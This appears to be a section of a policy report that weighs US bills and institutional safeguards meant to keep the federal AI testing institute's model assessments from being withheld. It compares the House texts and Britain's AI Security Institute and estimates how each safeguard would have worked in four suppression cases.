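Members of Congress have written several bills that would give the institute a legal basis, but the two most detailed House texts would let it keep its model assessments private. Neither text includes other safeguards, such as a fixed term for the director or automatic release of finished reports after a deadline. These exist only as general models of how governments can protect their science. No single safeguard would have dealt with all four cases: the Arlington report, the 2025 instructions, the June 2026 halt and the unpublished testing framework.

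### Bills that would establish the institute in law

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would create a centre inside NIST. Two Republicans, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, and two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, introduced it in February. A version of the bill cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024, MeriTalk reported, but never became law. In April Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a similar centre in a much broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). According to the think tank American Action Forum, that bill would also protect AI whistleblowers.

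Two House texts from June 2026 set out the institute's powers in more detail. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) two days after Trump signed his order on advanced AI. Transformer reported that a clause overriding state AI laws left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress, and that the sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately. One part became the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The House science committee approved it on 25 June, a week after its introduction, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

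| Point | Great American AI Act (draft) | AI Security and Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Commerce Department, outside NIST | NIST |
| Director | Commerce Secretary appoints, no fixed term | Commerce Secretary appoints through the head of NIST, no fixed term |
| Authorised funding | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 |
| Model assessments | No duty to publish | Director "may" publish |
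| Information from companies | Secret unless the company consents | Secret unless the company consents |
| Expiry | Three years after enactment | Five years after enactment |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would protect some of the institute's work by statute. It would require the institute to test leading American models as well as those of foreign adversaries, and no administration could drop either task without going back to Congress. The institute would also have to publish the standards and guidelines it helps to develop, after consulting AI developers.

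A separate clause headed "Optional publication" covers assessments and lets the director release them "as the Director determines appropriate". The text is dated 16 June, days after The Wall Street Journal reported the halt. The committee's vote was unanimous. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes questions at the session about funding and a cap on hiring experts, but no discussion of publication.

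Supporters could argue that the clause helps because it explicitly gives the decision to the director, so a White House official who ordered a halt would be using a power that Congress gave to someone else. But the bill does not limit the Secretary's power to dismiss the director, so a director who wanted to keep the job would probably comply.

Both House texts would also exempt information that companies share with the institute from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, using the Act's exemption for material that another statute protects. That exemption is a weak argument for withholding the Arlington report today, but if a similar exercise took place under either law, it could be a strong argument for withholding whatever the companies had supplied.

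The main argument for a statute is continuity. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes Obernolte as saying it would be "unhealthy" for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, supported him at the same hearing. But both texts expire, which would limit continuity. If Congress had passed the Great American AI Act in December 2026, the institute's legal basis would have lapsed in December 2029, less than a year into the next presidential term.

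Authorised funding is also only a ceiling, since Congress decides each year how much to provide. It gave the institute $10 million in each of the three years to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte wanted to raise the bill's figure from $20 million to $100 million but withdrew his amendment. Transformer's sources blamed a House rule that stops bills from exceeding the appropriations committee's limit, then $20 million. The Great American AI Act would partly avoid the problem by letting the institute charge large developers and licensed auditors and spend the fees without a further vote, though the institute would then depend more on the companies it tests.

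Any of these bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. In late November Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that Obernolte still hoped to get his summer AI bill through the House by then. The annual defence bill is another possible route, but in July the Senate voted against starting debate on it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The bill's AI-related provisions concern cyber threats and chip exports, according to press reports.

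The midterm elections may have an effect sooner than any of the bills. Democrats will control both houses from January, and their committee chairs could subpoena the Arlington manuscript without any new law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the subjects that lawmakers have promised to investigate, which include AI companies and ties between the White House and industry, but not the institute.

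### A director with a fixed term

With a fixed term, a director's tenure does not follow the electoral calendar. A director appointed in 2027 for six years, for example, would stay through the change of president in 2029. The law could also allow the Secretary to dismiss the director only for neglect or misconduct.

A fixed term does little without protection from early removal. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the monthly jobs figures, has a four-year term, but the statute allows earlier removal. Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report and about 18 months into her term.

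Stronger protection from dismissal might not survive in court. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to stop the president from firing senior officials. It has traditionally been more tolerant of limits on firing lower-ranking officials appointed by department heads, which would include the institute's director. With such protection, Collin Burns could have refused the White House's reported request to resign, but he would still have needed the White House for money and staff.

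Both House texts would give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This would address the complaint that officials ignored the institute in the dispute over Anthropic's models, but the public would not see the assessments.

### A deadline for publication

Under a default-release rule, a finished report comes out on a set date unless someone with the authority to stop it gives a permitted reason. Officials could no longer block a report by doing nothing. Neither House text on the institute includes this rule.

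Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to let the NSA review a powerful model before release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. The bill would give companies a protection from official delay that the institute's scientists lack.

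Rules on when governments must publish also have precedents. Britain's protocol for government social research tells departments to publish within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version. A 1985 budget office directive requires American statistical agencies to announce the release dates of major economic figures in advance. That calendar protected the jobs report of August 2025, which came out on schedule and angered the president, but he fired McEntarfer despite her fixed term.

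It is hard to decide when a 90-day limit should start. NIST could start it when an author submits a manuscript to the Editorial Review Board. If someone had submitted the Arlington report on 10 January 2025, the limit would have run out on 10 April, with the new administration in office and a legal duty already in place. But a manager who feared a report could ask the author not to submit it, or to make another round of changes first. The law would have to start the 90 days at a point that managers can't easily move, such as the end of testing.

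### Withholding only for hazard

Another approach limits the reasons for withholding a text. The best-known proposal is the Scientific Integrity Act, which Representative Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, has introduced in several Congresses, including in 2025. It would amend section 1009 of the America COMPETES Act to bar people covered by agencies' integrity policies from suppressing findings or delaying their release without scientific merit. The House science committee approved a version in 2019, but the bill has not become law.

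The act would have made it harder for the Commerce Department to delete its ban on political suppression, as it did in August 2026, because a department cannot repeal a statute. The act is weaker on enforcement, which it leaves mainly to each agency's own procedures. It also seems unlikely to apply to a White House official such as Sean Cairncross, who reportedly ordered the June halt.

A rule based on hazard would go further and list the only acceptable grounds for withholding. The closest wording is in the Great American AI Act, which would require the institute to publish periodic summaries of safety audits that private firms carry out at AI companies. The director could remove what was necessary "to protect trade secrets, national security, and public safety", a list that does not include political embarrassment. The clause covers only the audit summaries, not the institute's own model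 assessments.

The same draft sets stricter rules for companies. A developer that removes a passage from its own safety report must describe the kind of material it removed, justify the removal and keep the original for at least five years. The clause on the institute's summaries does not require any of this. Applying the companies' rule to the government would be a simple change to the draft.

Congress could also require written reasons for withholding a paper, though neither House text does. If a paper showed how a model could help someone make a nerve agent, an official would have to identify the dangerous pages, send the reasons to two committees within a fixed time and release everything else. The committees would at least learn that the paper existed. Members who asked in August 2026 why the institute's reports had stopped had no list of withheld papers to ask about.

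The main weakness is that officials can describe almost anything as a security risk. In the lawsuit over the testing framework, the government withheld all 60 pages it had found. A written reason is useful only if someone independent, such as the department's Inspector General or Government Accountability Office staff, can compare it with the text.

### A right for partners to publish

Outsiders contribute to much of the work behind NIST's AI publications. A contract could give them the right to publish their results after a short review, say 60 days, during which NIST could ask them to remove dangerous or confidential details but could not refuse permission. This too is a general model, and it follows a principle in a 1985 presidential directive that federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted unless the government classifies it.

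NIST's 2026 consortium terms require members to submit even opinion articles for clearance. A right to publish would replace that requirement with a presumption that members may publish.

Nobody would have to use the right. A non-profit that hopes for another government contract has a reason to stay quiet, and the companies whose products it tested may have their own confidentiality terms.

### Moving the tests elsewhere

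Several proposals would take testing out of NIST, the Commerce Department or the government altogether. The AI Security and Innovation Act lets the Secretary study whether the institute should become a separate agency within Commerce. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving testing to the departments of Energy, War or State. They worry that Commerce's main purpose, economic growth, could conflict with reporting honestly on the risks of American products.

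Moving the institute does not necessarily make it more independent, and the NSA would be a worse place than Commerce for publishing results. The American AI Security Act would put the NSA in charge of reviews, and a House intelligence bill would write the NSA's own AI Security Center into law and expand it, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. Analysts told the Journal, in the article Hindustan Times carried, that the institute was unlikely to keep sharing findings with the public if security agencies had more control.

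Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence in September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The president would appoint the new department's secretary and could dismiss them, so the department would be open to the same pressure as Commerce.

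A testing body that answered to Congress would be better protected. The GAO is the obvious example to follow, because only Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. No bill described here would give the GAO the job of testing AI models, and it would need technical staff that even the institute struggles to hire.

Obernolte and Trahan also introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would require developers of the largest models to undergo independent audits and report incidents. Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. The bill would reduce the public's reliance on the institute, but the information would come through the companies and the auditors they hire. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint called for a stronger government tester, but the Journal's account mentions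 no guarantee that the tester's findings would be published.

### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department, and no Act of Parliament sets out its powers. Like its American counterpart, it cannot regulate companies and depends on them for early access to models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised legislation to turn it into a more independent body, but no such law has followed.

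It publishes much more about American models than the American institute does. In September 2026, for example, it published a report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. It also holds some results back, as it did with its biology tests in 2024.

The British institute has no legal protection, so that cannot explain its publication record. Money is one likely reason, since the comparisons by AP and Transformer imply a British budget of $80–90 million. The House committee's $20 million would close little of the gap between the British and American budgets, while $100 million would more than close it. More money pays for more staff, who can write up tests while starting new ones. British ministers may also see more benefit in publicity, since reports on other countries' models give Britain a say in a field that American companies dominate.

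British ministers used their power over the institute in 2025, when they renamed it and narrowed its remit, a month before similar changes in the NIST research agreement. Transformer reported that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and that its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. These close ties to government may help the institute's findings reach decision-makers, but they would give it little protection if a prime minister wanted the reports to stop.

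### How the safeguards would have worked in the four cases

The table estimates how each safeguard would have performed. The estimates assume that the safeguard was already in force and that officials obeyed it.

| Safeguard | Arlington report | 2025 instructions | June 2026 halt | Testing framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The institute in statute, as in the House texts | No | Partly, for synthetic content | No, because publication stays optional | Partly |
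| Fixed-term director, protected from dismissal | No | Little effect | Perhaps | No |
| Deadline with default release | Yes, if the clock had started | No | Yes, for finished texts | No |
| Withholding only for hazard, with reasons to Congress | Probably | No | Yes, unless officials claimed a hazard every time | Partly, if the law covered policy documents |
| Partners' right to publish | Probably | Little effect | No | No |
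| Testing by a body under Congress | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Testing by the NSA | No | No | Worse | Worse |

A law covering only the institute would probably have missed the Arlington report, because the event grew out of ARIA, a programme that belonged to NIST more broadly. Giving partners a right to publish fits that case best, since Humane Intelligence could then have released the report without a government website, provided that it had a copy and wanted to publish it.

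The 2025 instructions would have been the hardest to limit with a rule on publication, because they changed what researchers would study and there was no finished text to release. Only duties set by statute could have limited them. Both the Senate bill and the Great American AI Act would require the institute to develop tools for labelling and tracing synthetic content, work that the March 2025 agreement dropped. Neither includes fairness or discrimination among the institute's duties, so Congress would leave that subject to each administration.

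The hazard rule would have helped most with the June halt, because officials would have had to justify withholding each assessment instead of stopping them all at once. They could still have sent Congress a series of nearly identical letters claiming a security risk, but the cyber results in the July assessment of Kimi K3 would have made a blanket claim hard to defend.

Rules written to protect scientific findings would not normally cover the testing framework, because it is a policy document. Here the bills that regulate companies might do more than those about the institute. The American AI Security Act would have the Commerce Department set the requirements through regulations, which agencies normally have to publish. The AI Security and Innovation Act would require the head of NIST, acting through the institute's director, to publish a definition of a "covered frontier system" within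 180 days. The June order left that definition to the NSA.

### Objections

The democratic objection is that scientists should not be able to overrule an elected government. It is strongest against protecting the director from dismissal. If a future director did favour a former employer, as officials reportedly feared Burns might, that protection would make the problem harder to fix. The objection is weaker against a deadline or a hazard rule, because Congress is elected too, and these rules would stop the president from hiding the institute's results but leave him free to choose what it studies.

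Research that is actually dangerous to publish is a more serious difficulty, because even a careful reviewer can misjudge the danger. A table showing which of five models is best at finding software flaws contains no instructions for an attack, but an attacker could use it to choose which model to steal. A deadline adds to the risk if a dangerous text can be published because a busy agency missed the date. One solution is to let officials extend the deadline once, for a stated period, so that a difficult case gets more time but isn't withheld indefinitely.

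Because the testing agreements are voluntary, companies could also respond to a duty to publish by no longer sharing unreleased models with the institute. This explains why both House texts provide for confidentiality, but the protection may be broader than necessary. It covers information "shared with or provided to" the institute, and a company could argue that this includes test results that depend on its cooperation.

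The British experience suggests that companies tolerate publication, at least when it follows a model's release and they can check the text for secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed both institutes to publish in 2024, and both companies still work with the British one. For models already on sale, the American institute could use ordinary paid access. American car safety regulators do something similar, as the Associated Press pointed out in its November report. They crash-test cars and publish the results, and a carmaker can't prevent a test by declining to take part.

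Mandatory access, as in the American AI Security Act, would remove the threat of companies withdrawing, but the law would send the information to the NSA, the agency with the least reason to publish it. Private evaluators are not an easy substitute because, as AP notes, the companies can limit their access or stop using them.

None of these rules would help when a scientist decides in advance to avoid trouble. Someone at NIST who wants to study whether a hiring program rejects older applicants may choose a safer subject, or leave the most awkward result out of the draft. Publication rules could even make this worse, because authors may keep their work in draft for longer if submitting a manuscript sets a deadline that annoys a manager.

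A public register of studies would help with part of the problem. Since 2007, US law has required many clinical trials to register publicly and report results, so outsiders can see which trials never reported. The institute could list each evaluation when it begins, with a date and a general subject but no company name. Readers could then compare the list with the institute's publications, which they can't do for the more than 40 evaluations that NIST mentioned in May 2026. Many trial sponsors have missed their reporting deadlines, so someone would need to check the register. It would also show only studies that had begun.
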